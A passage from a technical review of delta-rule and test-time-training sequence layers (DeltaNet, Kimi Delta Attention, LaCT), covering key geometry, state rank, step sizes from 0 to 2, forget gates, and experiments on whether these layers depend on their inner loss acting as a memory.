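A general rotation of W_K would change the model, because a later rotation cannot always undo the effect of rotating a vector before a nonlinear function. For example, a function that sets negative entries to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which has length 1. If (1, −1) is first rotated a quarter turn to (1, 1), the function leaves it unchanged, with length 1.41. Rotation preserves length, so no later rotation can make the two results equal. Two rows of W_K can still be swapped if their convolution weights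 and the matching query rows are swapped too. Nazari and Rusch therefore could not shrink the state by rotating the keys onto their most important directions, and had to delete whole entries instead.

### How much of the key space trained models use

The keys also limit what the state can hold. If the state starts at zero, a query at right angles to every key so far returns zero. The rank of the state, which is the number of independent directions it responds to, therefore cannot exceed the number of independent keys. The values limit the rank in the same way.

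Trained keys spread unevenly over the available dimensions. Song and Chen measured the participation ratio of the keys, which equals the number of dimensions if the keys vary equally in all directions and is smaller if a few directions dominate. In heads with 64 dimensions, the average was 11.6 for ordinary Kimi Delta Attention and 16.1 for Gated DeltaNet-2. At a ratio of 11.6, the typical overlap between two keys, after subtracting the average key and correcting for length, is about 0.29, compared with 0.125 if the keys spread evenly over all 64 dimensions. Trained networks therefore do not remove interference by making all keys orthogonal. Some of the overlap may be useful because it lets related tokens share stored information.

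Nazari and Rusch tested how much of this space a model needs by deleting half of the key and query entries in a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters and then training it further. Average accuracy on standard language tests fell from 59.4% to 58.3% with the best method of choosing entries and to 57.8% with random choice, so it mattered little which half remained. Retrieval accuracy fell much more, from 81.3% to 61.9% with another selection method, when the model had to find a hidden item in 4,000 tokens. Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters still found every item after the same reduction in its recurrent layers, perhaps because its softmax layers keep exact access to the text.

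Heads also differ in how much of their state they use. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, studied Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model whose recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet. About half of the recurrent heads kept a very low rank, while the rest approached the maximum of 128. Each head stayed in its group throughout a text and across prose, code and mathematics. Highly repetitive input lowered the ranks, as expected when the same keys recur.

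These results and other work that finds low-rank states in trained models use different measures of rank, so they need not conflict. A state's singular values are the strengths of its response along its main directions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues count every singular value that is at least a ten-thousandth of the largest. Nazari and Rusch divide the sum of the squared singular values by the square of the largest. A state with one singular value of 1 and 127 values of 0.001 has rank 128 by the first measure and almost exactly 1 by the second.

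Sun, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the split between heads comes from W_K and W_V, but forgetting could also produce it. If a head writes orthogonal pairs of equal size and halves its state at every token, only the latest 14 writes are large enough to count toward the state's rank. The rank would stay at 14 even if the head's keys covered all 128 dimensions. The theoretical analysis of the split leaves out forgetting, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

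Removing the low-rank heads from the standard version of Qwen3-Next cut accuracy at finding a hidden item from 93.8% to 46.9%, while removing the high-rank heads cut it only to 90.6%. All the published scores are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each test had only 32 questions and that the smaller drop was a single question. The low-rank heads clearly mattered in this test. Sun, Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the high-rank heads are redundant is less clear, because removing them from the version trained for longer reasoning lowered the same score from 90.6% to 62.5%.

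## Learned step sizes and forgetting

Besides keys, values and queries, training determines how a delta-rule layer computes its step sizes β_t and, in many designs, its forget gates α_t.

### Step sizes from 0 to 2

By the earlier formula, when the key has length one, a write multiplies the error on the current pair by 1 − β_t. It therefore multiplies the inner loss, which is half the squared error, by (1 − β_t)².

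| β_t | Error after the write | Inner loss after the write | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged | The layer ignores the token |
| 0.5 | half | a quarter | The stored value moves halfway to the new one |
| 1 | zero | zero | The new value overwrites the old one |
| 1.5 | half, with the opposite sign | a quarter | The stored value overshoots the new one |
| 2 | same size, with the opposite sign | unchanged | The error flips |

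The sigmoid in DeltaNet's original design keeps β_t below 1. In 2025 Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues extended the range to 2, the largest value at which a write cannot make old content grow. A layer can reach this range by doubling the sigmoid's output.

*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect on old content geometrically. A step of 1 gives the projection described earlier, while a step of 2 gives a reflection, which reverses the part of the state along the key instead of erasing it. The factor 1 − β_t is the eigenvalue of the matrix I − β_t k_t k_t^T along the key, the amount by which the matrix scales a vector in that direction. It is negative when the step size is above 1.

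Step sizes of 0.5 and 1.5 lower the inner loss equally, but only the larger one changes the sign of the error. A network can use that sign to store information.

### Tracking parity

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is whether it contains an even or an odd number of 1s. A delta-rule layer can compute it with a single number as its state. Suppose the key is always 1, the value is always 0, and the state starts at 1. (DeltaNet's state starts at zero, but a marker at the start of the text can write the 1.) The layer uses β = 2 for each 1 in the string and β = 0 for each 0. Every 1 then changes the state from S to S − 2(S − 0) = −S, and every 0 leaves it unchanged.

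For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the state starts at 1 and becomes −1, −1, 1 and −1. The final negative sign is correct because the string has an odd number of 1s, three.

Each of these writes is a gradient step on the squared error between the state and the value 0. The loss is ½ both before and after the step, because the step is twice as long as the one that would reach the minimum. A step with β = 1 would bring the loss to zero and erase the count. The built-in learning step is therefore useful here even though it learns nothing, and someone who knew only that the layer performs gradient descent would wrongly expect it to reduce the loss.

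Choosing better values to store could not replace the large step. Let the state be e after an even number of 1s and o after an odd number. Each further 1 must turn e into o and o into e, which reverses the sign of their difference. A write multiplies that difference by 1 − β, whatever value it stores, so 1 − β must equal −1, which means β = 2.

In practice the step size has to be very close to 2. With β = 1.9, each 1 multiplies the state by −0.9, so after twenty 1s the state has shrunk to 12% of its original size. Siems and colleagues cite work showing that linear recurrent networks correct such errors poorly over long sequences, even when suitable weights exist.

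### Swaps and rotations

Parity is the simplest case of state tracking, where each token changes a record in a way that depends on what the record already holds. Another case is following objects as someone rearranges them. The delta rule can swap two entries in one write. If the state is the row (a, b), a write with the key (1, −1)/√2, the value 0 and β = 2 subtracts (a − b)(1, −1), which leaves (b, a).

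Some changes need more than one reflection. To count modulo 3, a layer can rotate a point in the plane by 120 degrees at each token, returning it to its start after three tokens. Reflecting the point once per token with the same key would return it after only two. But two reflections in mirrors 60 degrees apart produce a 120-degree rotation. DeltaProduct, which Siems and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes several delta-rule steps per token, each with its own key and step size, so it can produce any rotation in the plane with two steps.

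Theorems from this line of work relate the number of steps per token to what one layer can track. At fixed numerical precision, a single DeltaNet or Gated DeltaNet layer cannot count modulo any number above 2, even with step sizes up to 2. Two such layers can, and so can one DeltaProduct layer with two steps per token. With n − 1 steps per token, one layer can track any rearrangement of n objects, which fits the fact that any rearrangement takes at most n − 1 swaps.

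Complex KDA gets the second reflection from Kimi Delta Attention's forget gates. There is one gate for each entry of the key, and Siems and colleagues let each gate range from −1 to 1. A gate of −1 reverses one coordinate, and the delta-rule step supplies the other reflection. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) shows that in the standard version, step sizes and gates between 0 and 1 keep every eigenvalue of a single update between 0 and 1. A single update therefore cannot reverse any direction in the state.

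The wider ranges help on tasks designed to require tracking. Siems and colleagues tested several ranges for Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Extending both gates and step sizes gave the best results on sequences longer than those in training, for permutations of three and four objects and for continuing periodic sounds. In language modelling at 1.3 billion parameters, however, Complex KDA only matched the standard version. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, found no consistent gain from letting their erase gate reach 2. Perplexity was 15.95 with the wider range and 15.90 without it. Sign flips may do little to reduce the training loss on ordinary text at this scale, or other layers may already do the tracking.

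### Step size and key length

The step size looks like a property of the optimizer, but it can be absorbed into the key and value. Define k̃_t = √β_t k_t and ṽ_t = √β_t v_t. The delta rule becomes

S_t = S_{t-1}(I − k̃_t k̃_t^T) + ṽ_t k̃_t^T

and β_t no longer appears separately. For example, suppose the state is 2. A write with key 1, value 4 and β = 0.25 changes it to 2 + 0.25 × (4 − 2) = 2.5. A write with key 0.5, value 2 and β = 1 also gives 2 + (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5.

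More generally, multiplying the key and value by any positive number c and dividing β by c² leaves the write unchanged. The step size is a separate quantity only because the layer normalizes its keys. Once every key has length one, β_t is the squared length of k̃_t, and the write splits into a key, a value and a step size in only one way. The inner loss for the scaled pair is β_t times the loss for the original pair, so one can also read β_t as the weight of that pair in the regression.

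Measured step sizes are therefore comparable only between layers that normalize keys in the same way. Under Schlag and colleagues' original normalization, for example, a key with 64 equal entries has a squared length of 1/64, so a write with β = 1 removes only 1/64 of the error.

*FG2-GDN* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the scaled form to give each entry of the key and value its own rate. For example, multiplying the key (0.6, 0.8) by the square roots of the rates 0.04 and 0.96 gives (0.12, 0.78), which has a squared length of 0.63. The write is then the same as an ordinary delta-rule write with β = 0.63, the unit key (0.15, 0.99) and a suitably rescaled value. A vector of step sizes therefore also changes the address, so it is partly a second way of computing keys.

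### Step sizes in trained models

Liu and Gu (2026), in *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*, recorded the step size β_t while training small Gated DeltaNet language models on about 10 billion tokens. The average stayed near 0.5 at every width they tested, with both training methods. Many tokens had step sizes above 0.5.

This average is weak evidence about what the models learned. Before training, the weights behind β_t are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the inputs to the sigmoid are spread evenly around zero and its output already averages about 0.5. The average would also be 0.5 if step sizes were near 0 for half the tokens and near 1 for the rest, and such a memory would behave very differently from one that moves halfway at every token. Liu and Gu wanted to check that the gates do not get stuck at 0 or 1, and the average is more useful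 for that.

Sun, Hu and colleagues measured the spread of trained rates in their 1.3-billion-parameter model, which has 18 layers and a separate rate for each key entry, using 1,408 tokens it had not seen in training. The rates covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, with a 5th percentile of 0.04 and a 95th percentile of 0.96, averaged over layers. Within a single token, the standard deviation across entries was 55% of the mean, close to the 58% of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Some of this variation came from certain entries having higher rates than others throughout the text. These figures do not show which tokens receive high rates.

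The benefit of separate rates is less clear. Adding them to Kimi Delta Attention raised average accuracy on standard language tests from 53.2% to 54.0%, but lowered the score on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, from 16.4 to 16.0. Sun, Hu and colleagues trained each model once, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

Gated DeltaNet-2, which separates erasing from writing, has an erase gate b_t and a write gate w_t, each with one number per entry. If S̄_t is the state after forgetting, the update is

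S_t = S̄_t + (w_t ⊙ v_t − S̄_t(b_t ⊙ k_t)) k_t^T

The layer can erase without writing when w_t = 0, or write without erasing, like linear attention, when b_t = 0. If every entry of both gates equals β_t, the layer is Kimi Delta Attention.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested the gates by replacing one at a time with its average over entries, which left the number of parameters unchanged. The full model found a hidden item in 2,000 tokens of text 89.8% of the time, compared with 84.6% with an averaged write gate and 71.4% with an averaged erase gate. Perplexity rose from 15.90 to 16.12 with the averaged write gate and to 16.55 with the averaged erase gate. Fine control over erasing therefore mattered more than fine control over writing. This fits the analysis of vector step sizes, because an erase gate changes the direction in which the layer reads its old content, while a write gate only rescales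 the new value.

### An erase gate that makes the state grow

An erase step that reads in one direction and writes in another can introduce an error and enlarge the state. Suppose the key is (0.6, 0.8) and the state is (0.8, −0.6), which returns 0 for that key. An ordinary delta-rule write of the value 0 would have zero error and change nothing. With an erase gate of (1, 0), the layer reads the state at (0.6, 0), gets 0.48, and subtracts 0.48 × (0.6, 0.8), leaving (0.512, −0.984). The state now returns −0.48 for the key, and its length has grown from 1 to 1.11.

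Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* that such growth can continue without limit after a single write, even when every gate lies between 0 and 1. In the example, any forget gate above about 0.90 would still leave the state longer than before.

The same thing happened in real training. With sequences of 64,000 tokens, three of eight pretraining runs of Gated DeltaNet-2 failed because the loss was no longer a valid number. Zhang, Hao and colleagues replayed one failed run on the sequence that triggered the failure, and the state overflowed at token 52,736. They then repeated the replay with the same keys and gates but set all writes after the first 64 tokens to zero. The state of Gated DeltaNet-2 still grew, while those of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention shrank. This is good evidence that the asymmetric erase step caused the growth, since no new content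 was entering the state.

The training loss showed little sign of the problem. One run finished normally even though an entry of its state had reached about 3 × 10^36. Shortly before the replayed run failed, nearly all of the state's strength lay in one direction, so it had lost most of its capacity to keep different pairs apart. The proposed repair spreads the erase gate evenly over the reading and writing sides, as FG2-GDN does with its rates, so a write can no longer amplify old content. In the version without attention layers, the repaired model scored 6.8 points higher than the original on retrieval from texts of 128,000 tokens.

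### How forget gates weight the past

In Gated DeltaNet, the forget gates after token i scale its contribution to a read at step t by their product, α_{i+1} × … × α_t. With a constant gate of 0.99, a contribution halves about every 69 tokens, and less than a ten-thousandth is left after 1,000 tokens. With 0.999, the half-life is about 690 tokens. The gates therefore set the weights of past key-value pairs in the regression used to fit the state.

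*Integral DeltaNet* (Oh, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this reweighting changes the answers. The state stores three pairs with the values No, Yes and Yes, in that order. The keys are unit vectors and the first is the sum of the other two, so its dot product with each of them is ½, and their dot product with each other is −½. The vector for No is orthogonal to the vector for Yes and √2 times as long. The layer answers with whichever of these two vectors has the larger dot product with what it reads from the state.

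Linear attention gives the wrong answer for both Yes keys. A read at the second key returns half of No plus half of Yes, and the layer answers No because No's vector is longer. If a forget gate of ¼ acts just before the second write, the read contains only an eighth of No, and the layer answers Yes. It also gets the third key right but now wrongly answers Yes for the first, so forgetting reduces the errors from two to one.

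No choice of gates or step sizes can remove the last error. Because the state is linear, its read at the first key is the sum of its reads at the other two, so if both of those favour Yes, the first does too. This limit comes from the keys, so it applies even to an exact least-squares solver. Oh and colleagues avoid it by adding a second state that keeps a slowly changing average of earlier states.

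The MesaNet heads with gates close to 1 keep old pairs for a long time. But in the replay experiment by Zhang, Hao and colleagues, the states of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention faded once writes stopped. At least on that sequence, the trained gates did not preserve early content indefinitely.

### Step sizes that fit the training length

For some tasks the right step size depends on how much the layer has already read. Suppose a layer repeatedly sees the same unit key, with noisy measurements of one quantity as values. With β_t = 1/t, the state is the average of all the measurements so far, which becomes more accurate as they accumulate. With a constant β, old measurements fade, and the variance of the state settles at β/(2 − β) times the variance of one measurement. For β = 0.1 this is 1/19, so even after thousands of measurements the state is only as accurate as an average of 19.

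*Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in models that read a table's labelled rows and predict the labels of new ones. DeltaNet, trained on synthetic tables with up to 1,000 rows, did well at first but became worse when a table was more than two to four times that long.

The state was large enough for longer tables. Schnurr and colleagues froze a trained model and used gradient descent to find the states that best fitted 128,000 rows. With these states, the model predicted better than their softmax attention model, but the frozen model's own writes had not reached states this good.

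The learned step sizes fell as the model read more rows. In a version trained on longer tables, they fell considerably further in the deep layers, which suggests that the original model had fitted its step sizes to the training length. Schnurr and colleagues tested this by multiplying the step size β_t by 256/(t + 256), which is about 0.2 at row 1,000 and 0.002 at row 128,000. The modified model kept improving beyond its training length and became only slightly worse on very long tables.

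On a benchmark of real tables, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1, the decay helped more when every token read from the final state. It raised the score from 0.802 to 0.814 in that setup, and from 0.807 to 0.810 in ordinary DeltaNet. Softmax attention scored 0.817.

Since the experiment changed β_t directly, it is stronger evidence than the measured step sizes alone. But the step sizes cannot be the whole explanation, because causal linear attention, which has no learned β_t, also became somewhat worse on long tables. The repair works only because the order of rows in a table does not matter. In a language model, the same decay would reduce the step size for a name first mentioned at token 100,000 to about 0.3% of its normal value, so the layer would hardly store the name.

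### Does a high step size mark an important token?

*Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks* (Pari, Bahlous-Boldi and Agrawal, 2026) provides some support for reading β_t as a measure of how much a token matters to the model. Its Gated DeltaNet models read 16 input-output pairs for each of three random 8 × 8 matrices. Four unlabelled examples then show which matrix the next question is about. These are too few to determine the matrix, so the model has to recognize it and use what it stored.

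Pari and colleagues first trained a model that reads all the examples twice before answering. On the second reading, the model already had information about which matrix the question concerned, and its step sizes in the final layer varied with that matrix. They grouped these step-size patterns into three types and listed the 21 positions with the highest step sizes in each. They then trained a second model to choose one of the three lists after its first reading and reread only those positions.

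| Method | Mean squared error, in thousandths |
|---|---|
| One reading | 67.06 (median 17.4) |
| Rereading positions chosen from β | 4.91 |
| Rereading the correct matrix's pairs | 2.30 |
| Rereading everything | 1.38 |

Each figure comes from three training runs. One bad run inflates the mean error for a single reading, so the median is the fairer comparison. Rereading still cuts the error by more than two thirds relative to that median.

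The step sizes therefore contain usable information about which tokens to reread. Pari and colleagues report no comparison with rereading 21 random positions, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement depends on the step sizes. A random choice from the 52 available positions would include, on average, six or seven of the relevant matrix's 16 pairs, so it might help too. Pari and colleagues also chose the final layer because its pattern matched the question most clearly.

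The result concerns a second reading, when the model has information about what it will need. The second model wrote all three matrices with roughly equal strength on the first reading, and wrote only the reread matrix more strongly. A high β_t can therefore reflect the current task as much as the token itself.

For a unit key, a write changes the state by β_t times the size of the error, so a high β_t does not guarantee a large change. If the state already returns the right value, a write with β_t = 1 changes nothing. A token with β_t = 0.1 and an error of 5 changes the state by 0.5, while a token with β_t = 1 and an error of 0.01 changes it by only 0.01. Pari and colleagues mention a related design, HOLA, that uses the product of β_t and the error size to choose which tokens to keep in an exact cache. Even a large change may have no effect on an answer if the layer later forgets or overwrites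 it, or if no query reads it.

The direct test is to set β_t to zero for one token in one head and see how the model's answer changes. In the earlier two-pair example, blocking the second write changes the read at the second key from the correct 0 to 0.6, but also changes the read at the first key from 0.64 to the correct 1. Whether a write helps or hurts therefore depends on the question, so the test has to specify the question.

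An experiment that blocks a write also has to specify what happens to later writes, because each one depends on the state before it. Suppose an experimenter blocks the first write and then reads with the second key. If the layer recomputes the second write, the state is empty and there is no error to correct, so the read is still 0. If the experimenter keeps the second write as it was, the state contains a correction for the missing first write, and the read is −0.6. Recomputing later writes measures the token's total effect on the answer, while keeping them fixed isolates the direct contribution of its own write.

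Replacing every β_t with a constant would test whether a model needs per-token step sizes, but not whether high values indicate important tokens. To test that, an experimenter could compare tokens with equally large writes, some due to a high β_t and others to a large error. If blocking the high-β_t tokens changed the model's answers more than blocking the others, the step size would carry information about importance beyond the size of the write.

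## Does the layer depend on its inner loss going down?

The equations of DeltaNet and TTT layers suggest that each write lowers the inner loss, so the state comes to hold the text's key-value pairs, and a later query retrieves the value stored under a matching key. If this account is right, a model should predict better the more closely its layers fit those pairs.

The equations alone do not show that a layer depends on its inner loss going down. The delta-rule layer that tracked parity, for example, did so with steps that left its loss unchanged. Finding out whether trained models depend on a falling inner loss takes experiments, and the results so far conflict.

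### The loss does fall in trained models

Sun and colleagues measured the inner loss in a TTT network with 125 million parameters, averaging over test sequences of 2,048 tokens. Each write lowered the loss on its own token. This is nearly automatic, because any small enough gradient step lowers the loss it is computed from, even in an untrained network. As the text went on, the loss after the write also fell further below that of the starting state, though it never reached zero. This second result is more informative, because it means that writes for earlier tokens also helped with later tokens.

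*DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the final state of a trained DeltaNet on every key-value pair in a text of 32,000 tokens. The squared error was 71% lower than with the empty starting state. Each head's state had 64 × 64 entries and could return arbitrary values for at most 64 independent keys, too few to store 32,000 unrelated pairs. Most of the improvement must therefore come from patterns that many pairs share. Such patterns are likely because the layer computes a key and its value from nearly the same tokens.

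These measurements show that the layers fit their pairs. They do not show that the rest of the network needs the fit.

### Four results against the memory account

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, by Junchen Liu and colleagues, is the most direct challenge to the memory account. Most of its experiments use LaCT, which Zhang, Bi and colleagues designed to run efficiently on GPUs (*Test-Time Training Done Right*, 2025).

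LaCT updates its state, a small network with three weight matrices, once per chunk of at least 2,048 tokens. The inner loss is the negative dot product between prediction and value, and the layer rescales the weights to a fixed length after each update. In language models, the state used for each token has been updated only on earlier chunks, so the layer also applies softmax attention to a window of the latest tokens to cover recent text. This attention uses the same keys, values and queries, and the layer adds its output to the output from the state.

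Liu and colleagues tested a LaCT language model with 760 million parameters and a smaller LaCT model for view synthesis, which predicts how a scene looks from a new camera position. They also tested ViTTT, an image classifier that uses the same kind of inner loss.

In one experiment, the two LaCT models took more inner gradient steps at inference, with their trained weights unchanged. The inner loss fell, as expected, but both models became steadily worse at their tasks.

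They also trained new models that used gradient ascent in the inner loop during both training and testing, so the inner loss rose. In a third experiment, the layer read from the state using the key instead of the query.

| Model | Language: perplexity (lower is better) | View synthesis: image quality in decibels (higher is better) | Classification: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
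| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Neither change did noticeable harm. Liu and colleagues give one figure per model, so the small improvements could be due to chance.

Finally, Liu and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of a trained view-synthesis model in two dimensions, using a method that keeps similar vectors close together. Queries and keys formed separate groups in every layer. Each layer therefore fits its state to keys but reads it with queries that are unlike those keys, and they argue that this cannot work as reliable retrieval.

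They conclude that these layers do not work as memories in practice. In their lay summary for the ICML conference, they make the milder claim that the memory picture is "incomplete".

### Rewriting the layer as linear attention

Liu and colleagues offer a different account, based on a theorem. Suppose the state's prediction is f(k) = Wφ(k), where W is the matrix of its last layer and φ stands for all the layers below. The last layer has to be linear and must not add a constant. As in TTT-MLP, a gradient step then changes W by an outer product. Its address is the feature vector φ(k), and its content is u = −η ∂ℓ/∂f, which is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, scaled and reversed. After t tokens, a read returns

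o_t = (W_0 + Σ_{i≤t} u_i φ_{i−1}(k_i)^T) φ_t(q_t)

where φ_i denotes the lower layers after i updates. This is linear attention with a trained starting state, in which φ_{i−1}(k_i) acts as the key, u_i as the value and φ_t(q_t) as the query. All three can depend on the earlier text. The theorem holds for any inner loss, and a further version covers momentum, which only changes the weight of each u_i. ViTTT's layers have a slightly different form, for which Liu and colleagues derive a similar formula.

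The formula is correct, but it also covers layers that clearly correct errors. In DeltaNet, φ leaves its input unchanged, and the formula becomes the delta rule written without the old state. In the earlier two-pair example, the second write was u_2 = −0.6, while ordinary linear attention would have written 0, and the difference is the error correction. When DeltaNet is described as linear attention, that correction is still present, as part of the values.

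Linear attention is also a memory. With orthogonal keys of length one, it returns every stored value exactly. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that its dot-product loss is the energy function of a continuous Hopfield network, a classical model of associative memory, and that its update is Hebb's learning rule. So the theorem cannot rule out that a TTT layer is a memory, though it helps identify what kind of memory the layer might be.

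### Removing the parts one at a time

If LaCT is essentially linear attention, its extra machinery should contribute little. Liu and colleagues removed it in six cumulative steps.

| Step | Perplexity | View synthesis (dB) | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| 1. Update only the last layer of the state | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% |
| 2. Stop rescaling the weights | 16.31 | 25.93 | 79.63% |
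| 3. Replace the small network with a linear map | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39% |
| 4. Remove learned step sizes | 16.12 | 25.70 | 79.39% |
| 5. Remove momentum | 15.97 | 25.70 | 79.39% |
| 6. Remove orthogonalization | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

When a step does not apply to a model, the figure from the previous step repeats. For ViTTT, step 6 removes a simpler gradient normalization.

The paper gives two figures for the total increase in perplexity, +0.87 and +0.4, because it uses two baselines. The final model's perplexity of 16.80 is 0.87 above that of the best variant, which updates only the last layer, and 0.37 above that of the original LaCT. The two figures for view synthesis, 0.24 and 0.2 decibels, differ for the same reason.

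Step 1 improved all three models, and the memory account can explain why. Updating the lower layers moves the addresses of old pairs, as in TTT-MLP, but fixing φ keeps them in place. Step 1 also made the layer more than twice as fast. After step 2, the state became a simple running sum that the hardware could compute in parallel.

Removing orthogonalization in step 6 raised perplexity by 0.83, more than any other step. Orthogonalization comes from an optimizer called Muon. Any gradient matrix can be written as UΣV^T, where U and V contain directions and the diagonal matrix Σ contains their strengths. Muon replaces the gradient with approximately UV^T, so weak directions in a chunk count as much as strong ones. The part of LaCT that most improved the language model's perplexity therefore belongs to the optimizer, and standard linear attention has no equivalent.

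Orthogonalization also makes Liu and colleagues' formula for LaCT incorrect. The formula treats the state as a sum of separately orthogonalized writes, but LaCT combines the gradients before orthogonalizing them, which can give a different result. For example, orthogonalizing a single number keeps only its sign, so 3 and −1 give 1 if the layer adds them first and 0 if it orthogonalizes them first.

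### Gradient ascent can store the same pairs

According to Liu and colleagues, gradient ascent works because it reverses the sign of the values, which the rest of the network can learn to undo. This explanation weakens their argument against memory, because ascent on the loss −v·f(k) is descent on v·f(k), the dot-product loss for the value −v. A model trained with ascent therefore still lowers an inner loss, but it fits pairs whose values are reversed.

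Suppose the key is 1, the value is 2, the step size is 0.5 and the state is a single number that starts at 0. Descent moves the state to 1, and ascent moves it to −1. Both results record the value equally well, as long as a later layer accounts for the sign.

The reversal is slightly harder to undo in a LaCT language model because the window attention uses the same values, so negating W_V would reverse the attention output too. The network would need to reverse only what it reads from the state, for example through the learned scale LaCT applies to it. The ascent model did as well as the original, so it evidently adapted in some way during training.

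This symmetry depends on the dot-product loss, which all three of Liu and colleagues' models use. With the squared error, ascent gives

S_t = S_{t−1}(I + β_t k_t k_t^T) − β_t v_t k_t^T

Reversing the value fixes the second term but not the first, which now amplifies old content along the key instead of removing it. With the same key and value as before, repeated ascent steps take the state from 0 to −1, then −2.5, then −4.75, while descent steps take it to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. If a layer used 64 orthogonal unit keys in turn with β = 0.5, its old content would grow by a factor of about 10^90 over 32,768 tokens. A DeltaNet trained with ascent could avoid this growth by learning tiny step sizes and very large values, but it would then behave almost like linear attention and lose its error correction.

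Hu's October 2026 reply to Liu and colleagues formalizes the symmetry and distinguishes retraining a model with ascent from reversing the sign in a finished one. The other weights can learn to undo a reversed sign during retraining, but not in a finished model.

### Extra steps in a model trained for one

The experiment with extra inner steps is weak evidence against memory, because a mismatch with training explains the damage more simply. The outer loop trained every other weight to work with the state that one step produces. A second step gives later layers an input they weren't trained on, whether or not the state is a better record of the text. Liu and colleagues also attribute the damage to this mismatch.

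A lower loss on the current chunk can also mean a worse memory of earlier ones. Suppose LaCT's state is a single row of two numbers, rescaled to length one after each step. It holds the value 1 under the key (1, 0), so the row is (1, 0). The layer now writes the value 1 under the key (0, 1). One step of size 1 gives (1, 1), which the layer rescales to (0.71, 0.71). A second step gives (0.38, 0.92) after rescaling. The inner loss on the new pair has improved from −0.71 to −0.92, but the value read for the old key has fallen from 0.71 to 0.38. The dot-product loss has no target value at which the updates stop, so each further step strengthens the new pair and weakens the old one.

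More optimization can help when training takes it into account. For example, Sun and colleagues' models improved with smaller mini-batches, having taken the additional gradient steps in training as well as in testing. *GradMem* (2026) describes a design that takes gradient steps on a set of memory vectors so that the model can reconstruct a text from them. The model then receives these vectors as extra tokens before its input. On a test of retrieving values by their keys, GradMem performed about as well as TTT-Linear with one gradient step on the memory vectors. With more steps, it was the strongest method overall, ahead of LaCT.

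### What the window attention can hide

The experiment that replaced queries with keys did so only for reads from the state. The language model's window attention kept its ordinary queries and could still retrieve anything in the latest 2,048 tokens.

That window covers most of what a model needs to predict the next word. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments on sequences of 2,048 tokens, a softmax model that could attend to only 64 tokens reached a perplexity of 12.37. With a window of 1,024 tokens it reached 11.00, close to DeltaNet's 11.01. Perplexity is therefore a poor test of whether a state retrieves distant information. Cai and colleagues compared four models with TTT layers at 760 million parameters. Late in long texts, their perplexities were within 0.5% of one another, yet sharing memory between layers raised retrieval scores by 2.1 points. Liu and colleagues report no retrieval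 scores for their altered language models, so ascent or missing queries may have damaged long-range retrieval without visibly affecting perplexity.

LaCT's state contributes something beyond what its window attention provides. Zhang and colleagues gave linear attention and DeltaNet the same window attention, and LaCT still predicted late tokens better and retrieved more than both. Larger states also helped more as the text got longer.

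The attention window cannot explain the view synthesis results. Attention in that model covers only the tokens of a single image, so information from the input images can reach the new view only through the state. Gradient ascent lowered the score by just 0.09 decibels, and using keys as queries did not lower it, so the state must have carried information about the scene in both cases.

Retrieval does not always need separate queries. If a layer reads with its keys, each token retrieves what the layer stored under similar tokens. This would not be enough for the recall task "A 1 B 2 A ?", where the layer must write 1 under the previous token but read with the current one. With one address for both, it would struggle to tell what followed A from what came before it. Image patches and much of ordinary text may not require that distinction. Liu and colleagues also do not state whether they retrained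 the models for this experiment, as they did for ascent. A perplexity below the original's would be surprising without retraining, but if they did retrain, W_K could have learned to work for both reading and writing.

The separation between queries and keys is weak evidence too. In linear attention, doubling every key and halving every query changes no output, yet it would separate the two groups in a plot. Queries can also have a large component in a direction that no key uses, and if the state starts at zero, that component has no effect on the output. Because LaCT's state is nonlinear, queries unlike the keys may cause errors there, but a plot of the vectors cannot show whether they do.

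### Nonlinear states can be bad at fitting

Li and colleagues found another case in which better optimization seemed not to help. In a LaCT model with 0.5 billion parameters, they compared the usual updates with updates computed entirely at the starting state, which ignore earlier writes. They tested whether the models, all with a window of 512 tokens, could find one hidden item in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With the updates that ignored earlier writes, the model found 37.9% of the items on average, compared with 28.3% with the usual updates.

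The average combines opposite effects on the three versions of the test. Ignoring earlier writes raised the score from 44.9% to 90.9% on the easiest version, but lowered it from 28.1% to 15.8% and from 11.8% to 7.0% on the two harder ones. It is therefore unclear which kind of update gives the better memory.

Li and colleagues compared how well two kinds of state, a linear map and a two-layer network, fit keys and values from a trained softmax model. After a single pass over the text, the linear map could reach a lower error, even though the network can represent more. The network reached a lower error only after many passes with frequent updates. A TTT layer normally gets one pass, which may be why replacing LaCT's small network with a linear map did not hurt the language model in step 3 above.

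Li and colleagues propose DeltaTTT, which makes a two-layer state easier to fit. One matrix learns by the delta rule to predict the value from the key. A second matrix then learns, also by the delta rule, to predict the same value from a nonlinear function of the first matrix's output. Within LaCT's architecture, the design raised average retrieval to 50.5%. When they stopped the second matrix from updating, average retrieval fell to 36.0%.

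| State, within LaCT's architecture | Average retrieval | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| LaCT, usual updates | 28.3% | 1.990 |
| LaCT, ignoring earlier writes | 37.9% | 1.984 |
| DeltaNet | 25.0% | 1.971 |
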